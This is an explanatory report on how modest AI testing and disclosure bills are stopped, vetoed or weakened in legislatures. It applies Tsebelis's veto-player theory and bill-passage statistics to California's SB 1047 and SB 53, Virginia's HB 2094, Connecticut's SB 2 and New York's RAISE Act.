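# Why modest AI testing requirements fail in legislatures

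## What counts as a modest testing requirement and where bills can be stopped

A modest testing requirement is a legal duty on developers of artificial intelligence to test their models, disclose the results, report accidents or give outside evaluators access. It does not require a license to develop AI or ban a class of models. Since 2023, legislators in the United States, Britain, Switzerland and the European Union have proposed many such duties. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted such laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Many other proposals failed, or passed only after losing much of their content.

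The duties usually fall on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A statute needs a measurable threshold, and California's law, SB 53, sets it at 10^26 computing operations used in training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported in October that by outside estimates only a few models exceeded this threshold. Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the threshold, although US government testing indicated that they were far easier to hijack than similar American models. More efficient training could also bring riskier models below the threshold. SB 53 therefore requires a state agency to review its thresholds every year from 2027.

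An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress could use it to cancel a state's testing requirements after the state has enacted them.

### The ladder of duties

Legislators have proposed six main duties. In rough order of strictness:

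1. Publish a safety framework. The developer writes a plan for identifying, testing and limiting severe risks, and makes it public. SB 53 is aimed at "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives as serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of $1 billion.
2. Publish test results. The developer discloses what its evaluations found, usually in summary.
3. Report incidents. The developer tells a public authority when something dangerous has happened, such as the theft of a model.
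4. Give pre-release access. A government body or outside evaluator runs its own tests before the public gets the model.
5. Submit to independent audit. An outside party checks whether the developer did what the law or its own framework requires.
6. Let an authority block release. An official can keep a model off the market.

As testing duties get stricter, outsiders make more of the decisions. A developer that only has to publish a framework still decides which risks count and how much risk is tolerable. Under an audit requirement, the developer still makes those decisions, but an auditor judges whether it has complied. If an authority can block release, that authority makes the final decision. This ordering is rough, because a reporting duty with heavy fines may burden a developer more than a loosely worded audit requirement.

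Publishing safety frameworks has the widest support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on the practice and cites bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) explains that Illinois legislators added a yearly third-party audit to the earlier California and New York model.

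A testing requirement is no longer modest if it lets an authority block a release, because the power to withhold permission amounts to licensing. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators first passed in June 2025 fell into a gray area just short of that. According to the Carnegie Endowment (July 2025), it would have barred releases that pose certain risks. Such a rule needs no licensing office, since the developer first judges whether a release is allowed and answers for that judgment afterwards. But unlike a duty to disclose, it still forbids some releases.

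Supporters of SB 53 have a good argument for calling it modest. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of the law codifies practices that the major companies already claim to follow. Some opponents object to regulating AI models at all. A June 2025 Carnegie Endowment essay describes the dispute between people who want rules for models and people who want rules only for their uses. Advocates of use-based rules say that developers need freedom to experiment without licensing regimes and extensive technical standards. For them, even a light duty on models regulates the wrong thing. The essay also notes that rules on use can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often more so.

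Others object to the sum of the duties. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a release from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warns of varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards across states. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), which speaks for start-ups, says outright that the central problem is inconsistency and not any single rule. This is a fair complaint about AI law in general, where states regulate chatbots, insurers and digital replicas in different ways. It has less force against frontier testing duties. Three states had enacted them by October 2026, on a largely shared model, and a start-up that builds on other companies' models does not train anything near 10^26 operations. The Illinois audit does give opponents one real point, that a state which starts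 from disclosure may not stop there. (Whether testing is too costly or too unreliable to mandate is a separate objection to the bills' merits.)

### The path of a bill

In most US states, a legislator introduces a bill in one of two chambers. Leaders refer it to a policy committee, whose chair commonly decides whether it gets a hearing. If the bill would cost public money, a fiscal committee reviews it next. Then the full chamber votes, and the other chamber repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must accept the changes or the two must negotiate a common version, sometimes in a conference committee. The governor signs or vetoes the result, and legislators can override a veto, usually only with a supermajority. Each stage is a veto point, where one person or body can stop the bill. A bill can also die because the session ends before it passes. Most states run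 two-year sessions, as MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* notes, so a bill that stalls in an odd-numbered year can often be taken up again the next year.

Bills in Congress follow the same outline but face more obstacles. In the House of Representatives, the majority's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators can prevent a final vote. The president can veto a bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Committees stop the most bills. TIME reported in 2014 that, on average, only 9.4% of introduced bills cleared committee.

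When a British government has a majority, the decisive veto point comes before Parliament sees any text, when ministers choose whether to bring a bill. The government controls most of the House of Commons timetable, and party whips get its members to vote together. The House of Lords can delay most bills but cannot finally block them. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), records that Labour promised "binding regulation" of the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and had introduced no legislation on it by October 2026. The government's AI Security Institute tests new models before and after release, as part of what Rough calls a non-legislative approach. An individual member can introduce a testing bill, but it rarely gets far without government time. In Switzerland, both chambers must agree to a bill, and in the European Union, the Parliament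 and the member states' ministers must agree on a text that the Commission proposes.

Proposals that meet one of these veto points end in one of four ways:

- Defeat in a vote. A committee or chamber votes, and the majority is against.
- Veto. The legislature passes the bill, the governor or president refuses it, and no override follows.
- Dilution. The bill becomes law after legislators have removed or weakened its duties. Connecticut legislators in 2026 took whistleblower protection for frontier developers' employees from the California and New York model, Babwah Brennen reports, and left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits.
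- No vote. A chair never schedules the bill, leaders never call it, or the session runs out.

A single proposal can have several of these outcomes. Brazil's Senate approved a broad AI bill in December 2024, but the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) still listed it as a matter for a committee of the other chamber in its May 2026 update. The bill had passed one veto point and had not yet received a vote at the next. The lack of a vote is the hardest outcome to study, because nobody has to cast a recorded vote or write a veto message.

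### Tsebelis's theory of veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis built the standard theory of how such stages shape policy. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as "an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required for a policy decision". Veto players have preferences and act at veto points, which are places in the procedure. Institutional veto players, such as a president or a chamber, get their power from the constitution. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) treats the theory as the main rival to Arend Lijphart's division of democracies into majoritarian and consensus systems.

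Tsebelis gives each player an ideal point in a space of possible policies. A player prefers a policy to the status quo if it is closer to that point. The policies that every required player prefers to the status quo form the "winset". Nothing can pass if the winset is empty, and only incremental change can pass if it is small.

The ladder of duties can serve as a one-dimensional example, with 0 for no duty, the status quo, and 1 to 6 for the duties from publishing a framework to blocking release. A player with ideal point x accepts anything between 0 and 2x. In this example, the senate's ideal point is 5, the assembly's is 3 and the governor's is 1.2. The senate would accept any duty on the ladder, and the assembly would accept any below 6, including audits. The governor would accept only duties below 2.4, so the winset contains only published frameworks and published test results. The governor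 would veto the bill if the sponsor insisted on audits, but a version diluted to fit the winset would pass. If the governor's ideal point were 0.4, the limit would fall to 0.8, below the mildest duty on the ladder, and the governor would veto the bill however it was amended.

Tsebelis derives three propositions from this geometry:

- Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset. It may leave it unchanged: a fourth player with an ideal of 4 would make no difference in the example.
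- Moving players further apart along the same line never enlarges it either.
- Divisions inside a collective player can enlarge it. If a chamber's center lies at distance d from the status quo, the policies its majorities could accept lie within d + 2r of that center, where r measures how scattered its members are. For a tightly united party r is close to zero, and the room for unexpected majorities disappears.

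Britain has one veto player under a single-party government, because the House of Lords cannot ultimately block a bill. The United States generally has three: the House, the Senate and the president. But Tsebelis applies an "absorption rule", which counts institutions with the same political makeup as one. He also accepts that powerful interest groups can be veto players in their own field, and that a committee chair can act as one. He leaves such players out of his comparison of countries because they vary so much, and says that case studies must identify them.

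The absorption rule can mislead when party is used as a proxy for preferences, as it did in California. Democrats held both chambers and the governorship in 2024, which would suggest a single veto player, yet Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader frontier-model bill. Two politicians of the same party may disagree about AI more than their shared affiliation suggests.

### Six stages at 80%

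The number of stages matters even when each one is friendly. Take a bill that needs a policy committee, a fiscal committee and a floor vote in one chamber, a committee and a floor vote in the other, and the governor's signature. Give it a probability of 0.8 at each of the six. If the stages are independent, its chance of becoming law is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^6 ≈ 0.26.

A bill with a 0.8 probability of clearing each of six stages fails about three times in four. If the probability at one stage falls to 0.2, the bill's overall chance of passing drops to about 7%. Opponents need to stop the bill at only one stage, and they can choose which one to contest.

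The stages are not independent, though, because the same parties, lobbyists and public mood affect several of them. The absorption rule accounts for this. Suppose half of all bills are popular and have a 0.95 chance of passing each stage, while the other half have a 0.65 chance. The average chance at each stage, taken over all bills, is still 0.8, but about 74% of the popular bills (0.95^6) and 8% of the others (0.65^6) pass all six stages. Overall, 41% of bills get through, compared with 26% if the stages were independent. If one underlying cause decided all six stages together, 80% would get through.

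Dependence can also work the other way. Legislators may vote for a bill because they expect a veto, and opponents may save their effort for the last stage. If each stage stops a different fifth of the bills, five stages stop them all. So if the chance of passing each stage is 80%, the chance of passing every stage could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Multiplying gives the right answer only if 80% is the chance of passing each stage for bills that have survived the earlier ones.

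A bill's text also changes between stages. The California Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) before the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, added the main transparency duties in July 2025. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how senators would have voted on those duties at the time.

### How many bills become law

Most bills fail, whatever their subject. In a January 2025 tally for the tracking service BillTrack50, Rogers (2025) counted 19,316 measures introduced in the 118th Congress (2023–24), of which 636, or 3.3%, passed. Legis1 counted only 274 that became law, or 1.4%. In the current Congress, members introduced 11,815 measures in 2025, according to a December tally by Rogers (2025), and Legis1 counted 101 laws in the first 534 days, to about late June 2026. That is under 1% even without the measures introduced in 2026, though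 Congress usually enacts many of its laws near the end of a term.

State AI bills do better. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives 1,208 bills and 144 laws for 2025.

| Measures | Introduced | Enacted | Share | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, 118th Congress | 19,316 | 274 | 1.4% | Rogers, Legis1 |
| State AI bills, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% | MultiState |
| State AI bills, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% | MultiState |
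| State AI bills, 2026 to July 1 | over 1,500 | 109 | about 7% | Engine, Babwah Brennen |

The 2026 figure is provisional because it combines two trackers and some legislatures were still sitting. Trackers also define AI laws differently, so Babwah Brennen counts 159 for 2025 while MultiState counts 144. Passage rates also vary by state. AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later* found that, in the five most common topic areas, Texas enacted more than a quarter of its 41 bills in 2025, while New York passed few of its 76.

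The 12% is far too high a benchmark for testing duties. Of the 144 laws of 2025, MultiState found that 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 contained no mandate and 22 bound only the public sector. That leaves 28 with specific mandates on private developers or deployers, about 2% of all AI bills introduced. The share is about 5% if measured against only the 589 private-sector AI bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Only two of the 28, in California and New York, were frontier safety laws. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* finds no federal regulation of frontier model development. In late September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

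Raw counts of failed bills can also mislead. Washington Monthly points out that some bills are little more than press releases, which inflates the number of failures, while others "die" on paper because a larger law has absorbed them. SB 1047 failed, but part of its purpose survived in SB 53, which the Assembly committee called "much narrower".

These rates are also the reason not to study failed bills alone. Suppose 100 AI bills go forward, 12 become law, and industry groups opposed 90% of both the bills that passed and the bills that failed. A researcher who read only the 88 failures would find industry opposition in about 79 of them and might well blame it for the result. But opposition would not explain which bills failed, because it was just as common among those that passed. Tsebelis cites Barbara Geddes's work on the same error in comparative politics, where scholars picked their cases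 by outcome. Studying only prominent bills has the opposite effect and makes passage look more common than it is. Of the five state bills that CSIS names, three had become law by October 2026, a higher rate than any tracker shows for AI bills overall.

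## Vetoes and veto threats by governors

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced the bill in February, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other advocacy groups sponsored it. Newsom gave his reasons in writing, so they can be checked against the bill's text.

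### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a loosely supervised model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill also covered other harms of similar gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

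Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut down every copy under its control, and publish a redacted safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

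The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations under the act.

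### Amendments, votes and opponents

Newsom received a milder bill than the one Wiener had introduced. An April version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), still included a "positive safety determination", a developer's formal finding that it could rule out hazardous capabilities in a model. Legislators later removed this provision, dropped perjury penalties and required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, which asks what a careful developer would have done. According to *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in the computing journal Communications of the ACM, these changes won the support of the AI developer Anthropic. Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed.

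The amendments did not widen the bill's majority. The Senate first passed it 32–1, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. The Assembly vote was 49–15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* from Senator Scott Wiener's office, though the wiki lists it as 48–16. The Senate then passed the amended bill 29–9.

AI researchers were divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited in the field, supported it, as did 37 employees of leading AI developers. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley opposed it, fearing that researchers would lose access to advanced open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to use and modify. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, 65% of Californians supported the bill.

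On August 15, two weeks before the bill's final passage, eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Governor Newsom urging him to veto it. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* names Zoe Lofgren as their leader and lists Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna among the signers. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that the bill concentrated on extreme scenarios while largely ignoring demonstrable harms such as deepfakes. They also thought that developers could not reasonably be expected to control what users did with open models, and that the bill put California's economy at risk "with very little public safety benefit".

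### Newsom's arguments against the text

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design but agreed with its supporters that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did not, although OpenAI had argued that national security risks were a matter for Congress.

Newsom first objected to the bill's threshold. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The bill partly addressed this by requiring a state agency to update the compute threshold every year from 2027 to capture models that posed significant risk. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million floor, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had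 cited as evidence that the bill was "not onerous". So Newsom was right that the bill would have missed a cheap but dangerous model. Testing the expensive ones could still have been useful, though, and covering cheaper models would have put duties on the smaller companies that opponents wanted to protect. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

His second complaint was that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". This is misleading. The developer of a covered model would have had to test it for critical harms however customers used it, but a shop that used the model to answer emails would have had no duties. The setting matters little for those harms, because a person who wants help with a biological weapon can ask the same general chatbot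 as everyone else.

Newsom also wanted rules that "keep pace with the technology itself". The bill did more to meet this goal than he acknowledged. It would have required developers to review their protocols every year, and the state to update its audit rules and guidance every year from 2027. The standard of reasonable care would also have changed with industry practice, since courts could have compared a developer's protocol with those of its peers.

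Newsom's objection about evidence was stronger. He wrote that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", but he did not define the phrase or say how much evidence would be enough. SB 1047 told developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and required state rules to be consistent with it. The institute was still developing that guidance, so the legal duties depended partly on unfinished documents. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the charge about evidence "patently absurd" because leading AI minds had crafted the bill. That appeals to their standing and does not answer the objection. A better reply is that the bill would have produced some of the missing evidence by making developers record tests that others could repeat.

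He did not estimate how much the bill would harm innovation, and noted only that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The serious worry about innovation concerned open models. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer who had tested a model properly might be liable after someone else modified it. The bill limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but the developer would still have had to test for the risks of later modifications and take reasonable care over modified copies. This burden could have been heavy for developers of open models, because nobody can recall an open model once others have downloaded it.

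Wiener also objected to the timing, saying he would have welcomed this input "when there was time to make changes to the bill". If the governor's office did hold its criticisms back, Wiener had to amend the bill without knowing what Newsom, the last veto player in Tsebelis's terms, would accept.

### How modest SB 1047 was

Wiener's office called the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure" that codified promises the largest companies had already made. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, argued that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under tort law, the body of law on compensation for harm, so the bill would mostly have clarified how to meet that duty. They also acknowledged that it would have broadened the state's authority by letting the attorney general go to court over an imminent threat, whereas someone who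 sues over negligence usually has to wait until harm has occurred.

SB 1047's requirements for a published protocol, incident reports and an audit were modest. It is less clear whether its ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk was also modest. Developers would not have needed an official's permission to release a model, but their judgment could have been challenged in court. The first version of New York's RAISE Act falls in the same gray area. SB 1047's shutdown duty and its rules for operators of large computing clusters, who would have had to check their customers' identities, went beyond testing and disclosure.

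In his veto message, Newsom criticized none of these duties individually and did not discuss the audit, the 72-hour rule or the ban on risky releases. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". Taken literally, his objections concerned which models the bill covered and how much evidence supported it. How demanding the duties were probably mattered more to him than he indicated, since he later signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold but, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted, did not require the ability to shut a model down. Either way, the veto is poor evidence that he would have refused a bill limited to disclosure.

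### Virginia's HB 2094

In February 2025, Virginia legislators passed a bill regulating high-risk uses of AI, the approach Newsom had recommended. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24. HB 2094, by the Democratic delegate Michelle Maldonado, covered AI systems used in consequential decisions in areas including employment, lending, health care, housing and insurance (Levi and Ridgway, 2025, *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*). Developers would have had to disclose their systems' risks and limits and try to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI use that unlawfully disfavors a protected group. Organizations using the systems would have had to adopt a risk management plan or follow recognized industry frameworks, according to IAPP. HB 2094 was not a frontier testing bill, but it would have imposed disclosure and assessment duties, and it met similar objections.

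The Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2094* (2025) records that the House passed the bill 51–47 and the Senate passed it 21–19, and that the House then accepted the Senate's changes 52–46. Democrats held 51 House seats and 21 Senate seats at the time, so the votes look like a party-line split, though at least one Republican must have supported the bill in the last vote.

Youngkin opened his explanation, *Governor's Veto* (Virginia governor's office, 2025), by crediting his administration with thousands of new technology jobs and writing that the bill risked reversing the state's growth. He added that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and privacy, that a rigid framework did not suit a fast-moving industry, and that small firms without legal departments would suffer most. His claim about small firms is plausible, but he gave no figures for the cost. Existing law does apply to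 an employer who discriminates with software, but a rejected applicant who does not know that software scored the application can hardly complain about it.

*Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (Davis Polk, 2025) noted that people saw the bill as friendlier to business than Colorado's 2024 act. That did not satisfy business groups, and it put off some natural supporters. The privacy group EPIC welcomed the veto in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) because the bill had too many loopholes and exemptions.

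### Connecticut's SB 2 and the veto threat

A governor can also stop a bill without vetoing it. Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024, written by Senator James Maroney, was another bill against algorithmic discrimination. Democrats controlled both chambers, and Governor Ned Lamont was also a Democrat. A proposed compromise failed to satisfy Lamont on April 22, but the Senate passed the bill two days later, 24–12 on party lines.

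House Speaker Matt Ritter had already warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call a vote on the bill unless it addressed the administration's concerns. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024) noted that not calling the bill would spare Lamont from openly threatening a veto, which he disliked doing. After the Senate vote, Ritter indicated that he might call the bill unless the administration said outright, "We would veto the bill." Lamont then told reporters that he would veto it. According to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), from CBIA, the state's main business lobby, House leaders soon decided not to call the bill, and it died when the session ended on May 8.

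A veto threat works because a speaker has little to gain by ignoring it. Floor time is scarce in the last days of a session, and a vote would make members take a public position on a bill that the governor has promised to veto. It would also expose a disagreement within the party.

Maroney tried again in 2025 and gave up much more. MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* reports that the amended SB 2 dropped every obligation on developers, including impact assessments and a duty of care. It also no longer mentioned algorithmic discrimination. CT Mirror (2025), a Connecticut news outlet, reported in May that the Senate passed it 32–4 this time, with all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans in favor. Lamont was still worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" across the states. His chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, said that a state with 1% of the US population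 should not be among the first to regulate AI. Ritter again declined to call the bill for a vote. In a statement from the Connecticut Senate Democrats, Maroney attributed the bill's failure to the veto threat.

In 2026 Maroney and Lamont made a deal. The new bill, SB 5, included two of the governor's own proposals: a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can test products under lighter rules, and protections for minors who use social media and chatbots. CT Mirror (2026) reported that the Senate passed it 32–4 on April 21, the same tally as the year before. The House, which had twice not held a vote, passed it 131–17 on May 1. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), from the Connecticut governor's office, announced the signing on June 2.

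The identical Senate votes suggest that the governor's position decided the outcome, but the bill had changed as well. The version Lamont signed, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), does not require frontier developers to test anything. Its section on those developers contains only whistleblower protection, including an anonymous reporting channel at the largest ones. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, compared with $10 million under SB 1047 for a first serious violation involving the cheapest model it covered.

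### Why governors refuse their own party's bills

Youngkin's veto is easy to explain because the other party had passed the bill almost alone. Newsom and Lamont, however, opposed bills from their own side. One reason is that a governor is responsible for the whole state's economy, while a legislator answers to one district and can specialize in one subject, as Maroney did in AI. This responsibility can make governors cautious in very different states. Newsom feared for California's position because so much of the industry was there, and Lamont's administration feared for Connecticut because it was too small to go first.

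Opponents also have fewer people to persuade once a bill reaches the governor. To defeat SB 1047 on the Assembly floor, they had to keep it below 41 of 80 votes; after that, they had to persuade only Newsom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Youngkin for a veto on February 19, the day the Virginia Senate passed HB 2094 and a day before the House gave its final approval. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, complained that Newsom had listened to "the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world". He agreed with them on the result, but this does not prove that they persuaded him, and supporters could write to him too.

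The effect of national ambition is harder to assess. Commentators have long treated Newsom as a likely presidential candidate, and such a candidate has reason to avoid a reputation for driving away an industry or its donors. But the same ambition could favor signing a bill that most voters support. Lamont kept up his opposition through two sessions without being a presidential contender. All of these pressures remained when Newsom signed SB 53, so they make refusal easier but don't determine what happens to a particular bill.

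Overrides are rarely a remedy. All three states require two-thirds of each chamber, which gives these numbers if every member votes:

| Bill | Chamber | Votes in favor at final passage | Needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California Senate | 29 of 40 | 27 |
| SB 1047 | California Assembly | 49 of 80 | 54 |
| HB 2094 | Virginia Senate | 21 of 40 | 27 |
| HB 2094 | Virginia House | 52 of 100 | 67 |
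| SB 2 (2024) | Connecticut Senate | 24 of 36 | 24 |
| SB 2 (2025) | Connecticut Senate | 32 of 36 | 24 |
| SB 2 (both years) | Connecticut House | no vote | 101 |

SB 1047 passed the Assembly with five votes fewer than an override requires, and some who had voted for it would probably not have voted to overrule a governor of their own party. California legislators rarely override vetoes. Virginia's House sustained Youngkin's veto on April 2. In Connecticut, the Senate had enough votes to override in both years, but the governor's veto threat kept the bill off the House floor, so it is unknown whether the 101 representatives needed for an override would have supported it.

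## How bills were weakened to win a signature or survive it

Because legislators can rarely override a veto, a sponsor whose governor objects usually has to accept a weaker bill. California's legislators made concessions on SB 53 before the final vote in September 2025. New York's legislators made concessions on the RAISE Act after passing it, to get Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. Colorado's governor signed the state's AI bill in 2024, and legislators replaced the law two years later, before any of it had taken effect.

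### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. Li and Chayes had opposed SB 1047, yet MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) found the group's draft principles surprisingly close to the vetoed bill. The final report, published in June 2025, favored transparency, incident reporting and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It also called third-party risk assessment "essential for building a more complete evidence base".

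Wiener's first version of SB 53, in early 2025, mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies. In July, after the experts' report, he added the main duties on developers. They would have to publish a safety protocol, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days. These duties never included SB 1047's liability for harm, so nobody had to bargain it away, and Wiener ended one social media post about the new text with "No liability". In *The State of State AI Law*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) attribute the shift from liability to transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047.

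The bill then became stricter. At a hearing on July 16, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly independent audits of whether each large developer followed its own protocol, and Wiener agreed. The audits would have started in 2030, to give auditing firms time to develop. The committee also lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50. Developers would have had to report the first time a model crossed a danger threshold they had set. But the committee exempted developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less, a cutoff Anthropic had recently proposed. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the bill 9–0 despite industry objections.

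By early September, legislators had undone much of this. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a second hearing on September 11, lists 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, legislators removed the audit, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million.

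Some less prominent changes matter as much. The July text made any theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run a copy) a reportable incident. In the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would have nothing to report under that clause until someone was hurt. The signed text also drops the duty to report a crossed danger threshold. Developers must still assess the risks of models they use only internally, but they send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office, whereas the July text would have made them publish the assessments. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and the committee pointed out that these include outside testers and auditors.

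The attorney general also lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. The Department of Technology will instead recommend changes, which the legislature can ignore.

Some changes strengthened the bill. Developers that exceed the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold now have to publish a basic report on each new model. The signed text also explicitly requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it does not.

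It is only partly clear who asked for what. Wiener told the September hearing that he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also described negotiations with Newsom's administration. That was a change from 2024, when Wiener complained that the governor's criticisms had come too late for him to amend SB 1047.

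Business groups got some of what they wanted. In a joint letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet welcomed the reduced detail in the safety frameworks and the switch to summaries in the model reports. They also asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for permission to withhold trade secrets without justifying each redaction, but the signed law contains neither.

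These groups objected to sparing smaller developers, and cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. Newsom's experts had given the same warning. The higher revenue threshold was the opposite of what the groups wanted, and fits better with Wiener's own explanation that he did not want to burden start-ups as heavily as "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI".

The last amendments moved the bill further from the experts' recommendations on audits, although Billen said they brought it closer to the recommendations. The experts' report recorded doubts about whether there were enough qualified auditors, but the committee had set the 2030 start date to address that problem.

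The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists nearly 50 supporters of the bill, including unions, the University of California, the California Democratic Party and many AI safety groups. The eight opponents it lists are all business associations. The Assembly committee named only one frontier developer, Anthropic, as a supporter. In its letter, Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and warned that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programs. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the bill. It already published a safety framework and detailed model reports, so the law would require little new work from it while holding its competitors to the same standard. When Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked why the large platforms had taken no position, Wiener replied that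 he could not speak for them.

The Assembly passed the final text 59–7 and the Senate accepted it 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29. He described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### New York's RAISE Act and chapter amendments

Hochul used California's SB 53 almost literally as a blueprint. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the bill was still waiting for her decision when Newsom signed SB 53.

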